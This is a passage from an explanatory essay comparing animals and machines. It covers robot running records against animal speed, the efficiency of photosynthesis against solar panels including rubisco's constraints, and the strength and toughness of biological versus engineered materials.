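| Power | Refuelling power, kW/kg | 0.8 | 28,500 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Frame | Stiffness per density, MPa·m³/kg | Under 10 | 71 (carbon fibre) |
| Frame | Strength per density, kPa·m³/kg | Under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque, N·m/kg | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Actuation | Power, W/kg | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 |
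| Sensing | Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensing | Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | About 10 |
| Control | Signal delay, share of a leg's natural period | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
| Control | Neurons | 10⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |

Machines matched or beat animals on most measures. Eyes and cameras can both detect single photons, and a human eye has about as many light sensors as a new smartphone camera has pixels. Muscles produce two to five times as much torque per kilogram as motors without gears, but suitable gears and springs can close that gap.

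Animals clearly led in stored energy and in the number of neurons and sensors spread through the body. They also compared better with robots at insect size than at human size. For example, the tiny piezoelectric actuators in small robots produce no more power per kilogram than muscle does.

Animals' lead in stored energy is smaller than it looks in the table. The figure for petrol is the engine's work output, while the figure for fat is the energy in ATP, which muscles still have to turn into work. If a quarter of the fat's energy becomes work, as in a cyclist's legs, fat supplies about 2.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. That is slightly less than petrol and about 13 times as much as a battery with an efficient motor. At 10.9 kilowatts per kilogram, the battery would be empty after 72 seconds.

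The neuron counts are also hard to interpret, because the machines in that row are chips that imitate neurons, while most robots use ordinary processors. Some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons, so it's unclear how many a runner needs.

### Integration as the explanation

Burden and colleagues concluded that animals outperform robots because their parts work together better. They imagined a cyborg with the best part of each kind: fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors everywhere, fast electronic wiring and an enormous neural network. They suspected that engineers could not make it as agile or robust as a real animal, even in a simulation with unbreakable frames and perfect information.

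They gave four reasons why combining parts is difficult. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they don't know exactly what to optimize. Improving one part can make another worse. Combinations of parts can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts alone. There are also too many possible combinations to try them all.

CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* describes such a trade-off in HAMR-Jr, a penny-sized robot that Kaushik Jayaram, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier designed with colleagues at Harvard. Relative to its size, HAMR-Jr runs about as fast as a cheetah, but it moves poorly sideways and over bumps. A cockroach can run over gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks. Jayaram suggests building robots from units that each combine several functions, as a muscle contains its own energy supply and nerves. Each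 leg of his CLARI robot, for example, has its own motor, sensors and control circuit.

The conclusion rests on elimination, which is weaker than a direct test. Nobody built or simulated the cyborg, and the paper ranks whole animals and robots only roughly. In the commentary *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden explains that the ranking is rough because existing measures were inadequate and the team did not want to embarrass colleagues. Burden accepts that better fuel alone explains why animals go farther without refuelling, and that this advantage disappears if there are petrol stations or sockets on the way.

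### Robot running since 2024

Humanoid robots then became much faster in a year. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2025, the winner of the 400 metres took 88 seconds, and people controlled many of the robots remotely (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). In August 2026 Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026). The human record is 43.03 seconds.

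Humanoid robots' 100-metre record fell three times in five days at the same Games, to 9.39, 8.86 and finally 8.64 seconds, all faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58 (for the last run, see Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). The robots ran on a level indoor track, and it is unclear whether the winner steered itself. The robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). At the end of the final, robots collapsed one after another and some were carried away on stretchers (Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits*, 2026).

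The Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 was a harder test. Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, steered itself and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with about 57 minutes for the human record (Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026)). Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, but the rules multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, so its official time was about 58 minutes.

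The 2025 winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and only six of 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. The 2026 course included slopes, curves and narrow sections, and a judge followed each robot in a golf cart to record rule violations and battery swaps (Beijing municipal government's *Who is Winner?* (2026)). Lightning's batteries can be changed without shutting the robot down, according to Caixin Global (2026). The engineer Katie Byl told Krywko that racing humanoids needed several battery swaps and compared their support teams to a "mobile pit crew".

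Four-legged robots have improved quickly too. Hound ran 100 metres in 19.87 seconds in October 2023, a world record at the time, according to its builders at KAIST, a South Korean research university. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 36-kilogram robot BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds and reached 10.74 metres per second on concrete. On a treadmill it reached 13.2 metres per second and stayed above 10 for 86 seconds.

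| Run | Robot's time | Conditions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, humanoid, 2026 | 8.64 s | Indoor track | Bolt 9.58 s, a zoo cheetah 5.95 s |
| 400 m, humanoid, 2026 | 38.15 s | Indoor track | Human record 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon, humanoid, 2026 | 50 min 26 s | Roads, self-steering, battery swaps allowed | Human record about 57 min |
| 100 m, four legs, 2026 | 12.2 s | Straight line | Trained sprinter 11.2 s in the same test |
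| Marathon, four legs, 2024 | 4 h 19 min 52 s | One charge, remote steering | Slightly faster than the average person |

### Which of the 2024 findings still hold

The claim that animals are faster at every size no longer holds for people on a track. Humans are slow for their mass, however. Tao and colleagues use a formula that relates a mammal's top speed, in kilometres per hour, to its mass in kilograms:

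v = 25.5 × m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × m^(−0.6)))

For a 70-kilogram mammal this gives 17.5 metres per second, while Bolt reached a little over 12. For a mammal of BP2's mass it gives 16.6 metres per second. BP2 reached 65% of that speed outdoors and 80% on the treadmill. Robots have therefore run faster than the fastest people, but probably not faster than a typical mammal of the same size.

Robots also still have less range than people. According to KAIST, RAIBO2 ran its marathon on slopes of up to 10 degrees without a battery change, while members of its team took turns of about 10 kilometres each. Its projected range is about 64 kilometres, roughly the distance Ranger walked at a much lower speed. A 70-kilogram person with 18% body fat carries enough energy to run about 1,700 kilometres at a cost of transport of 0.37. Nobody could run that far without eating, but a tenth of that distance is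 still more than twice RAIBO2's range.

Cold and snow widen the gap. In November 2026 a humanoid robot called Qestr started an Antarctic ultramarathon alongside 25 people, in temperatures as low as −24°C. It wore an insulated coat and ran out of battery after about 3 kilometres, according to 新京报's *人形机器人南极马拉松首秀，穿羽绒服跑3公里后耗尽电量* (2026).

These records don't overturn the findings on rough ground and robustness. The Beijing half-marathon followed city roads, and even there one robot fell at the start and another bumped into a barrier. Tao and colleagues based BP2's mechanical design on a model of straight-line running, which doesn't cover turning or sideways movement. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, said a more meaningful and difficult question is whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.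 Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* adds that the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions, so their times do not replace the human records.

BP2 is also the best evidence so far for the paper's explanation. Most engineers make a robot's legs as light as possible, but cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy legs. Tao and colleagues started from Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fall into step, because each moves the beam and the beam moves the other. In a running robot, the body acts as the beam. When BP2 runs at 10 metres per second, its thigh needs a torque of about 250 newton-metres to reverse direction, 2.5 times what the motor can supply. In the team's model, the motion of the body and the other limbs supplies much of the rest.

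The motors in BP2's hind legs peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts. Hound's motors peaked at about 1,706 watts, but its top speed was only 6.5 metres per second. Better use of similar motors seems to account for much of the 65% gain in top speed, though BP2 is also 9 kilograms lighter and has springs in its legs. The comparison illustrates how a robot can have motors that outperform muscle and still run more slowly than an animal, because speed depends on how the whole body moves.

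Parts still matter, however. During BP2's 86-second run, its most heavily loaded hip joint warmed by about 1.8°C per second, or about 155°C in total. Hot motors produce less torque, so the robot eventually can't keep its balance at that speed. Honor's team credits its half-marathon result partly to a powerful liquid-cooling system. BP2 also starts slowly. It accelerated at 2.4 metres per second squared, compared with 4.8 for the trained sprinter, and lost nearly a second in the first 5 metres.

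Burden and colleagues expected robots to outrun animals eventually, even though animals have had a thousand to ten million times as many generations to improve. Engineers can copy a good design from one robot to another, whereas a cheetah can't inherit better legs from a cockroach. They can also train many simulated robots at once and share what each one learns.

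## Turning sunlight into usable energy

Animals run on food, and nearly all the energy in food comes from sunlight that plants or algae captured. A robot can get its electricity from a solar panel. Over a year, most crops store 1% or less of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, while a good panel turns more than 20% into electricity. A fair comparison has to allow for the difference between stored chemical energy and electricity.

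### What a leaf keeps

Photosynthesis loses energy at every step. In *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, Zhu, Long and Ort (2010) estimated the smallest possible loss at each step for the two main types of plant, assuming a leaf at 30°C in air with 387 parts per million of carbon dioxide (CO₂). C3 plants, such as wheat, rice and soybeans, first turn CO₂ into a compound with three carbon atoms, while C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first turn it into one with four.

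| Energy left after each step (%) | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Only wavelengths of 400–700 nanometres count | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection and light passing through | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Every photon drops to the energy of a red one | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Separating electric charges | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Building sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

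Chlorophyll works with visible light, which carries just under half of the sun's energy. A blue photon has up to 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll loses the extra as heat almost immediately. The remaining energy goes to the reaction centres, where it pulls an electron away from a chlorophyll molecule. Under the laws of thermodynamics, at most 63% of a red photon's energy can do work there.

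A C3 plant needs three ATP and two NADPH, which carries energetic electrons, to build one molecule of CO₂ into sugar. Making one NADPH takes four photons and moves six hydrogen ions across a membrane. ATP synthase needs four of these ions to make each ATP. Eight photons therefore supply both NADPH molecules and exactly enough ions for three ATP. The sugar stores about 55% of the work that those photons make available.

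Photorespiration happens because rubisco, the enzyme that attaches CO₂ to a sugar, sometimes attaches oxygen instead. Each time it does, the plant uses about nine extra photons. At 25°C this raises the number of photons needed to capture one molecule of CO₂ from 8 to 13, and the number rises further as the leaf warms. C4 plants mostly prevent this by pumping CO₂ into the cells that contain their rubisco. The pump uses two more ATP per CO₂, which takes four more photons, so a C4 plant needs 12 photons per CO₂ at any temperature. Extra CO₂ in the air also makes rubisco attach oxygen less often, and according to *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008) the C4 advantage disappears near 700 parts per million.

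Finally, plants burn some of their sugar to grow and repair themselves. Zhu and colleagues assume this takes 30%, the low end of what crops use.

Cannell's figure of up to 28% for turning sunlight into ATP probably refers to the light that leaves can use. It can't be a share of all sunlight, because in the table only 23.4% remains before the cell makes any ATP.

### The good steps and the bad ones

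Some of these steps are close to the limit. A plant releases one molecule of oxygen for each CO₂ it fixes, which takes 9 or 10 photons in laboratory experiments, compared with a minimum of 8. *Thermodynamics of primary photosynthesis* puts the observed efficiency of turning red photons into sugar at 35%, close to the maximum for eight photons, and concludes that it may be difficult to improve on evolution. Zhu and colleagues' chain gives a similar efficiency of 34% (12.6/37.2).

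However, the minimum of eight photons comes from the plant's own design. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, explain that plants use two photosystems in series, and each electron needs energy from both. Both photosystems absorb nearly the same colours, so they compete for light, which cuts the efficiency almost in half. In a better design, one of them would absorb infrared light out to about 1,100 nanometres. Some bacteria have pigments that absorb this light, but plants do not. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from chemistry that the first photosynthetic organisms inherited from ancestors that did not use light.

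Crops in the field fall short of the efficiencies in the table. *Improving crop yield potential* gives about 2% for C3 crops and 3% for C4 crops in favourable conditions. The main reason is that leaves can't use all the light they absorb when it is bright. In dim light a leaf uses more than 80% of the photons it absorbs, but at half of full sunlight it uses as little as 25%, and in full sun less than 10%. The leaves at the top of a field lose most of the light they absorb as heat, while the leaves below them get too little.

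A wild plant that lets light through helps its neighbours compete, so selection favours plants that absorb more light than they can use. A farmer, though, would prefer top leaves that absorb less. Researchers are trying to reduce this excess absorption by breeding algae with fewer light-gathering pigments and by giving crops paler or more upright leaves.

Breeders have already improved most of the other factors. Zhu and colleagues describe a modern soybean variety in Illinois that intercepted 89% of the usable light over the season and put 60% of its biomass energy into the seeds. It converted only 3.2% of that intercepted light into biomass, or about 1.5% of the full spectrum. Multiplying these gives about 0.8% of the season's sunlight in the harvested beans. When the researchers raised the CO₂ around the plants from 380 to 550 parts per million, conversion improved by 19% and yield by 15%,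 so better photosynthesis does produce more food.

The best plants do far better than soybeans. *Echinochloa polystachya*, a C4 grass from the Amazon, converted 7.8% of the usable light it intercepted over a year, or about 3.8% of the energy in the full spectrum.

### What a solar cell keeps

A solar cell is a semiconductor in which light frees electrons. A photon can free an electron only if its energy exceeds the semiconductor's bandgap, which is 1.12 electronvolts for silicon. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a cell with one bandgap. *Characterizing Fill Factor Limitations in Perovskite-Silicon Tandem Solar Cells* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists their assumptions. The cell absorbs every photon above the bandgap and none below it. Each absorbed photon frees one electron, which quickly loses its surplus energy as heat. The circuit collects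 every electron except those that fall back and emit light.

This last loss is unavoidable, because anything that absorbs light also emits it. It keeps the voltage below the bandgap. The highest voltage the cell can reach is:

V = (kT/q) × ln(J_sun/J_0 + 1)

Here q is the charge of an electron, J_sun is the current that sunlight produces, and J_0 is the current that corresponds to the cell's own glow at room temperature. For silicon, J_sun is about 44 milliamps per square centimetre and J_0 is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the same units, which gives a highest voltage of 0.88 volts. A cell can't deliver its highest voltage and its highest current at the same time. The share of their product that it delivers is called the fill factor, which is at best 0.87 for silicon.

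| Energy left after each step (%), ideal cells | Silicon | Perovskite on silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the cell | 100 | 100 |
| Photons below the bandgap pass through | 80 | 80 |
| Surplus energy turns into heat | 49 | 60 |
| Voltage stays below the bandgap | 38 | 49 |
| Fill factor | 33 | 43 |

The Shockley-Queisser limit on efficiency is about 33.7% at the best possible bandgap. It applies to single-junction cells, and engineers have already passed it with tandem cells, which put a high-bandgap material on top of a low-bandgap one. The top layer absorbs the energetic photons and loses less of their energy as heat than the lower layer would, while the remaining photons pass through to the lower layer. Perovskites, a family of crystals that engineers can tune to a bandgap of about 1.7 electronvolts, pair well with silicon. The two layers are usually wired in series, so their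 voltages add, but the layer that produces less current limits the current of the whole cell.

An ideal two-layer solar cell with freely chosen bandgaps would reach about 46% efficiency. More layers or more exotic materials raise this limit, and Blankenship and colleagues give 66% as the thermodynamic maximum for unconcentrated sunlight.

pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists the best silicon cell at 28.1% efficiency and the best silicon module, a complete panel of 1.9 square metres, at 26.4%. Electrons in silicon sometimes transfer their energy to other electrons instead of emitting light, which lowers silicon's efficiency limit to about 29.4%. The record cell has reached about 96% of that limit.

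Tandem cells have more room to improve. In July 2026, the Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) announced a perovskite-silicon cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, certified by a European test laboratory. That is 83% of the 43% limit for that pair of materials. Larger devices are less efficient, and the best tandem module of 1.7 square metres reaches 29.4%. Wang and colleagues find that the largest loss in such cells is now in the fill factor, at nearly 11%, partly because charges leave the perovskite layer too slowly. Perovskites also need to last longer before tandem cells can compete on cost.

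### Blankenship's comparison, then and now

Comparing a panel's electricity with a crop's biomass makes the panel look better than it is. Electricity must be used or stored immediately, while a plant's sugar keeps through the night and the winter. Researchers also rate panels in bright sun, but rate crops over a season that may last only a few months.

Blankenship and colleagues dealt with this by giving the panel a chemical job too. They connected it on paper to an electrolyser, a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. This is a good match, because splitting water takes 1.23 electronvolts of free energy per electron and photosynthesis stores 1.24. They then averaged both systems over a year. A commercial silicon panel of the time turned 18% of sunlight into electricity, lost 5% of that to the changing angle of the sun, and fed an electrolyser that was 80% efficient:

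0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

If the panel's voltage doesn't suit the electrolyser, efficiency drops to 10–11%. Over a year, crops typically store no more than 1% of the solar energy they receive, and microalgae in bioreactors store about 3%. During their fastest growth, C3 plants store 3.5% and C4 plants 4.3%, about three-quarters of their respective maximums in Zhu and colleagues' table.

Solar panels and electrolysers have improved a lot since 2011, and the best electrolysers now reach around 95% efficiency. The table repeats the calculation with the same 5% loss and no voltage mismatch.

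| Panel | Electricity | Hydrogen, 80% electrolyser | Hydrogen, 95% electrolyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial silicon, 2011 | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Record silicon module, 2026 | 26.4% | 20% | 24% |
| Record large tandem module, 2026 | 29.4% | 22% | 27% |

The record silicon module with the older electrolyser outperforms the Amazonian grass by a factor of about five. Comparing a record panel with an average crop would be unfair.

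People can't eat hydrogen, but some bacteria can live on it and CO₂. In 2016, a Harvard group led by Daniel Nocera and Pamela Silver used such bacteria to store about half of the electrical energy it supplied in biomass and alcohols. With the record silicon module, that would put 12.5% of the sunlight's energy into bacteria, compared with 0.8% in soybeans. The Harvard figure assumes a supply of pure CO₂, while a soybean plant collects its own from air that contains about 0.04%. Making fertilizer for the bacteria and processing them into food would also take energy.

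Other adjustments also shrink the gap. Panels typically cover only a third to a half of the ground in a solar farm, so the 12.5% becomes about 4–6% per hectare, still at least five times the soybeans' efficiency. The plant figure also already accounts for the energy the plant used to build itself, while the panel figure leaves out the energy used to make the panel. This omission matters little for a panel that lasts 25 years, because it generates that much energy in about one year.

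For turning sunlight into fuel, organisms are a floor that engineers passed long ago. Plants still surpass engineered devices in other ways. They collect CO₂, water and light with equipment that grows from a seed, and they make an enormous range of complicated molecules. Blankenship and colleagues point out that no solar device comes close to this or can copy itself. Growing and reproducing this way has also let plants cover much of the planet despite their inefficiency. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* estimates that photosynthesis captures about 130 terawatts, 6.5 times the world's primary energy consumption, at a global average efficiency of 0.25–1%.

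### Is rubisco a bad enzyme?

Rubisco looks like an obvious mistake. It is at least two billion years old and nearly all life depends on it, yet a plant's version processes only about three molecules of CO₂ per second, when many enzymes handle hundreds or thousands. Plants make up for this by producing huge amounts of it. It also confuses CO₂ with oxygen. Biologists describe its accuracy by its specificity S, how strongly it prefers CO₂ when both gases are equally concentrated:

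oxygen reactions / CO₂ reactions = [O₂] / (S × [CO₂])

Inside a C3 leaf there is about 40 times as much dissolved oxygen as CO₂, and rubisco's specificity for CO₂ over oxygen (S) is around 90. The ratio of its reactions with oxygen to its reactions with CO₂ is therefore about 0.45, or nearly one for every two.

Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued in 2006 that rubisco may nevertheless be nearly as good as it can be. Most enzymes tell molecules apart by holding them in a pocket of the right shape. Rubisco instead changes its sugar into a reactive form, which combines with whichever gas molecule arrives, without the enzyme binding the gas first. The enzyme can favour CO₂ only by stabilizing the arrangement of atoms partway through the reaction, and it does this best when that arrangement already resembles the six-carbon compound that CO₂ produces. But an enzyme that binds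 this compound tightly also takes longer to cut it in two and release the products, so a more selective enzyme is slower. *Cyanobacteria as a Platform for Biofuel Production* adds that attempts to make rubisco more selective by mutation had always made it slower.

The first evidence for the trade-off came from about 20 species. In 2019 Avi Flamholz and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 300 and found a much weaker link between speed and specificity. They still found the enzyme tightly constrained. More than 95% of the rubiscos catalyzed 1 to 10 reactions per second, and any improvement in capturing CO₂ came with a similar improvement in capturing oxygen.

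Related species also have similar enzymes because they inherited them, so 300 species do not provide 300 independent tests. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* corrects for this. The strongest remaining trade-off, between speed and affinity for CO₂, explains only 21–37% of the variation, so species have considerable room to improve one without giving up the other. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* describes a family of rubiscos, found in red algae among others, that sacrifice less speed for their high specificity.

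*Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* reports that the gene for rubisco's main part has also changed more slowly than over 98% of other genes. Its other main finding is that the enzyme is still improving, so it has not reached its optimum. The slow change fits the idea that evolution has had trouble finding improvements.

*Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* (Cummins, Kannappan and Gready, 2018) also disputes that chemistry alone determines rubisco's efficiency. In a reply, Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) stress how little anyone knows about the reaction's mechanism. This gap in knowledge weakens both sides' arguments, because nobody can calculate L for the enzyme without knowing the mechanism.

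Another approach is to look for a much better rubisco in nature. *Highly active rubiscos discovered by systematic interrogation of natural sequence diversity* (2020) tested 143 little-known types. The fastest, from a bacterium, catalysed 22 reactions per second, about seven times the speed of a plant's enzyme, but only when CO₂ is plentiful. At a CO₂ concentration C, an enzyme with top speed k works at a rate of k × C/(C + K), where K is the concentration at which it reaches half its top speed. In a C3 leaf, where C is about 6.5 micromoles per litre, the fast enzyme would run at less than 0.6 reactions per second because its K is over 250, while a plant's enzyme, with a K of about 20 in air, runs at 0.7.

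*Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* describes a larger search in 2025 that measured about 500 types from across the enzyme's natural range. It attributes the enzyme's slowness to a likely chemical compromise. The search is decent evidence that no exceptionally fast rubisco exists in nature, though either the same few chemical steps or a shared ancestry would produce this result.

Laboratories can also try changes that evolution may never have tested. In 2025 Noam Prywes and colleagues made thousands of single mutations to a bacterial rubisco, nearly every one possible, and put them into *E. coli* that could grow only if the enzyme worked. Most mutations did not help, but a few improved its affinity for CO₂. The same year, chemists at MIT used laboratory evolution to improve a fast bacterial rubisco that oxygen inhibits, raising its efficiency in the presence of oxygen by up to 25%.

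These gains are modest, and the second started from an enzyme adapted to low oxygen. They show that some rubiscos can be improved, which refutes the claim that every rubisco is perfect for all conditions. Nobody has yet produced one that is several times better than a plant's under the conditions inside a leaf. Natural performance may well be roughly a ceiling for this enzyme in this chemistry, even if the original argument for that view was too simple.

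Engineers can work around rubisco instead. One group put a pathway from *E. coli* into the chloroplasts of the small plant *Arabidopsis*, where it recycles the waste from rubisco's reaction with oxygen using less energy than the plant's own pathway. Algae grown in flue gas from power stations, which contains about 10% CO₂, have almost no photorespiration. But even without photorespiration, a C3 plant would keep only 70% of 12.6%, or 8.8%, of the energy in sunlight. That is nearly twice its present maximum but less than half of what a record panel and an electrolyser could store.

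## Strength and toughness of materials

As with flight, whether the biological or the engineered material performs better depends on the measure. A solid wooden beam weighs about a quarter as much as a solid steel beam that bends the same amount under the same load, but steel is over four times as strong as wood and twenty times as hard to crack.

### Stiffness, strength and toughness

Stress is force per unit area, and strain is the fraction by which a material stretches. Stiffness, E, is stress divided by strain while the material still springs back. Strength is the stress at which the material breaks or deforms permanently. Engineers give stiffness and strength in gigapascals (GPa), and one gigapascal is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

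Toughness is resistance to the growth of cracks. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, and for a small crack of length a in a material under stress σ, the intensity of that stress is roughly:

K = σ√(πa)

The crack spreads when K reaches a critical value K_c, the fracture toughness, measured in MPa√m. Extending the crack by one unit of area takes an energy of K_c²/E. Fibres are too thin for a fracture toughness test, so engineers measure how much energy they absorb before breaking.

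Anything that flies or runs has to carry its own weight, so designers often divide these values by density. Strength divided by density determines how long a hanging cable can be before it snaps under its own weight. The limit is about 5 kilometres for structural steel and 86 kilometres for ordinary spider silk.

### Ideal strength and flaws

The bonds between atoms set an upper limit on strength. Imagine pulling apart two planes of atoms a distance s apart. The stress between them rises, peaks and falls to zero once the gap has grown by some distance d. If it follows half a sine wave, its starting slope has to match the stiffness, which gives a peak of:

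ideal strength = (E/π) × (d/s)

If the attraction between atoms falls to zero once they are pulled apart by a third of their normal spacing, the ideal strength of a material is about E/9, where E is its Young's modulus. *Extreme strength observed in limpet teeth* (Barber, Lu and Pugno, 2015) uses a range of E/10 to E/30. For steel, that range is 7–20 GPa, yet structural steel breaks at about 0.4 GPa.

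Metals fall short of their theoretical strength because their crystals contain misplaced rows of atoms, which let one plane slide over another a row at a time, and brittle materials fall short because they contain cracks. Ritchie (2021), in *Toughening materials*, puts the toughness of silicon at about 1 MPa√m. By the formula above, silicon with a crack 10 microns long would break at 0.18 GPa, and with a crack 10 nanometres long at 5.6 GPa. Large pieces are weaker because they are more likely to contain a bad flaw. Leonardo da Vinci noticed in the fifteenth century that long wires carry less than short ones of the same thickness.

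Very thin fibres cannot contain large flaws. Theory suggests that fibres thinner than about 30 nanometres break near their ideal strength even if they have flaws. Limpets scrape food off rocks with teeth made of such fibres. About 80% of a tooth's volume is fibres of goethite, an iron mineral, each around 20 nanometres thick.

Barber and colleagues used an ion beam to carve samples about a micron wide from limpet teeth. They glued each one to the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures tiny forces by how far a small lever bends, and pulled until it snapped. Only about one sample in ten survived the preparation. Their strengths ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 GPa and averaged 4.9 GPa, the highest on record for a biological material. Samples four times as long were not noticeably weaker, which suggests that flaws did not determine their strength, though the scatter could hide a small decline.

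The ideal strength for a material as stiff as the limpet tooth is 4–12 GPa, so B/L is at least 0.4. That supports treating biological performance as a ceiling for goethite, but engineers can use other materials. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, have a stiffness of about 1,000 GPa, which gives them an ideal strength of 33–100 GPa. The limpet tooth reaches 5–15% of that limit.

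### The comparison

The strengths of limpet teeth and carbon fibre below, and the record for silk, come from Barber and colleagues. Kevlar's strength comes from National Geographic, and nacre's toughness from *Biomimetic Design of Biopolymer‐Based Water‐Resistant Food Packaging Materials*. The density of limpet teeth is estimated from their ingredients, and the nanotube strengths come from tests on single tubes. The other figures are typical handbook values.

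| Material | Density (g/cm³) | Stiffness (GPa) | Strength (GPa) | Strength per density (kPa·m³/kg) | Fracture toughness (MPa√m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limpet tooth | 3.7 | 120 | 4.9 | 1,300 | – |
| Spider silk | 1.3 | 10 | 1.1 (record 4.5) | 850 (record 3,500) | – |
| Tendon | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 90 | – |
| Spruce, along the grain | 0.45 | 11 | 0.09 | 200 | 6 |
| Bone | 2.0 | 18 | 0.15 | 75 | 2–20 |
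| Nacre | 2.7 | 70 | 0.13 | 50 | 10 |
| Structural steel | 7.85 | 200 | 0.4 | 50 | 140 |
| Aluminium alloy | 2.8 | 70 | 0.57 | 200 | 27 |
| Aramid fibre (Kevlar) | 1.44 | 110 | 3.0–3.5 | 2,100–2,400 | – |
| Carbon fibre (T1000G) | 1.8 | 290 | 6.5 | 3,600 | – |
| Single carbon nanotube | 2.2 | 1,000 | 11–63 | 5,000–29,000 | – |

Per unit of weight, ordinary silk is weaker than the limpet tooth, but the best silk on record is much stronger and nearly matches the carbon fibre. Sample size also matters, because factories make carbon fibre by the kilometre while the limpet samples were a few microns long. Scale is a problem for nanotubes too. A yarn spun from them usually fails far below the strength of a single tube, because only weak forces hold neighbouring tubes together and they slide apart.

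Silk's advantage is the energy it absorbs before breaking. A fibre that stretches in proportion to its load absorbs σ²/(2E) per unit volume, where σ is its strength and E its stiffness. This gives about 70 megajoules per cubic metre for the carbon fibre, 50 for Kevlar and 100 for the limpet tooth. Ordinary spider silk absorbs about 160 because it stretches by more than a quarter of its length before breaking. Per kilogram, that is three times as much as the carbon fibre, which suits a web that has to stop a flying insect.

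### Why a light beam can be made of wood

Steel, aluminium and spruce have almost the same stiffness per unit of density, about 25 in the table's units. A rod that only has to resist stretching would therefore weigh about the same in all three. Bending is different because thickening a beam makes it much harder to bend.

Take a beam of length ℓ with a square cross-section of side b, fixed at one end. If a force F at the free end moves it by a distance x, then:

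F/x = E b⁴ / (4ℓ³)

The beam's mass is ρb²ℓ, where ρ is its density. Solving the first equation for b² and substituting gives:

mass = 2 × √((F/x) × ℓ⁵) × ρ/√E

The first part depends only on the job, so the material with the highest √E/ρ makes the lightest beam. The next table applies this to a one-metre beam that dips by one centimetre under a load of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

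| Material | √E/ρ | Mass of the beam | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.8 | 1.11 kg | 12 mm |
| Aluminium | 3.0 | 0.67 kg | 15 mm |
| Spruce | 7.4 | 0.27 kg | 25 mm |
| Carbon-fibre composite | 7.6 | 0.26 kg | 13 mm |

Spruce almost equals a composite of carbon fibre and resin. For a beam that must not break, the same reasoning gives an index of σ^(2/3)/ρ, where σ is the strength in megapascals. With the strengths in the larger table, spruce scores 45, aluminium 25 and steel 7. Gibson, Ashby and colleagues (1995) found that woods, palms and bamboo are among the most efficient materials for beams, plates and columns. They attribute this to stiff fibres combined with hollow cells.

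The cellular structure of spruce raises √E/ρ by an estimated factor of 1.8 compared with solid cell wall. The cell walls fill about 30% of the wood's volume, and stiffness along the grain falls in proportion to density, so √E/ρ rises by a factor of 1/√0.3. Bamboo also has a tubular stem with most of its fibres near the outside, where bending stresses are largest, which makes it 2–4 times as efficient as solid wall material.

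Engineers can do the same with steel by making it into tubes, so wood's lead over steel is smaller in practice than in the table. Wood is also weak across the grain, and a wooden beam takes up more space than a steel one.

### How brittle ingredients make tough shells and bones

Strength and toughness tend to conflict. A soft metal can deform around the tip of a crack and blunt it, but a material that deforms easily is not very strong. Hard minerals can't deform, so a crack runs straight through them. Ritchie puts the basic toughness of strongly bonded brittle solids at no more than about 1–3 MPa√m.

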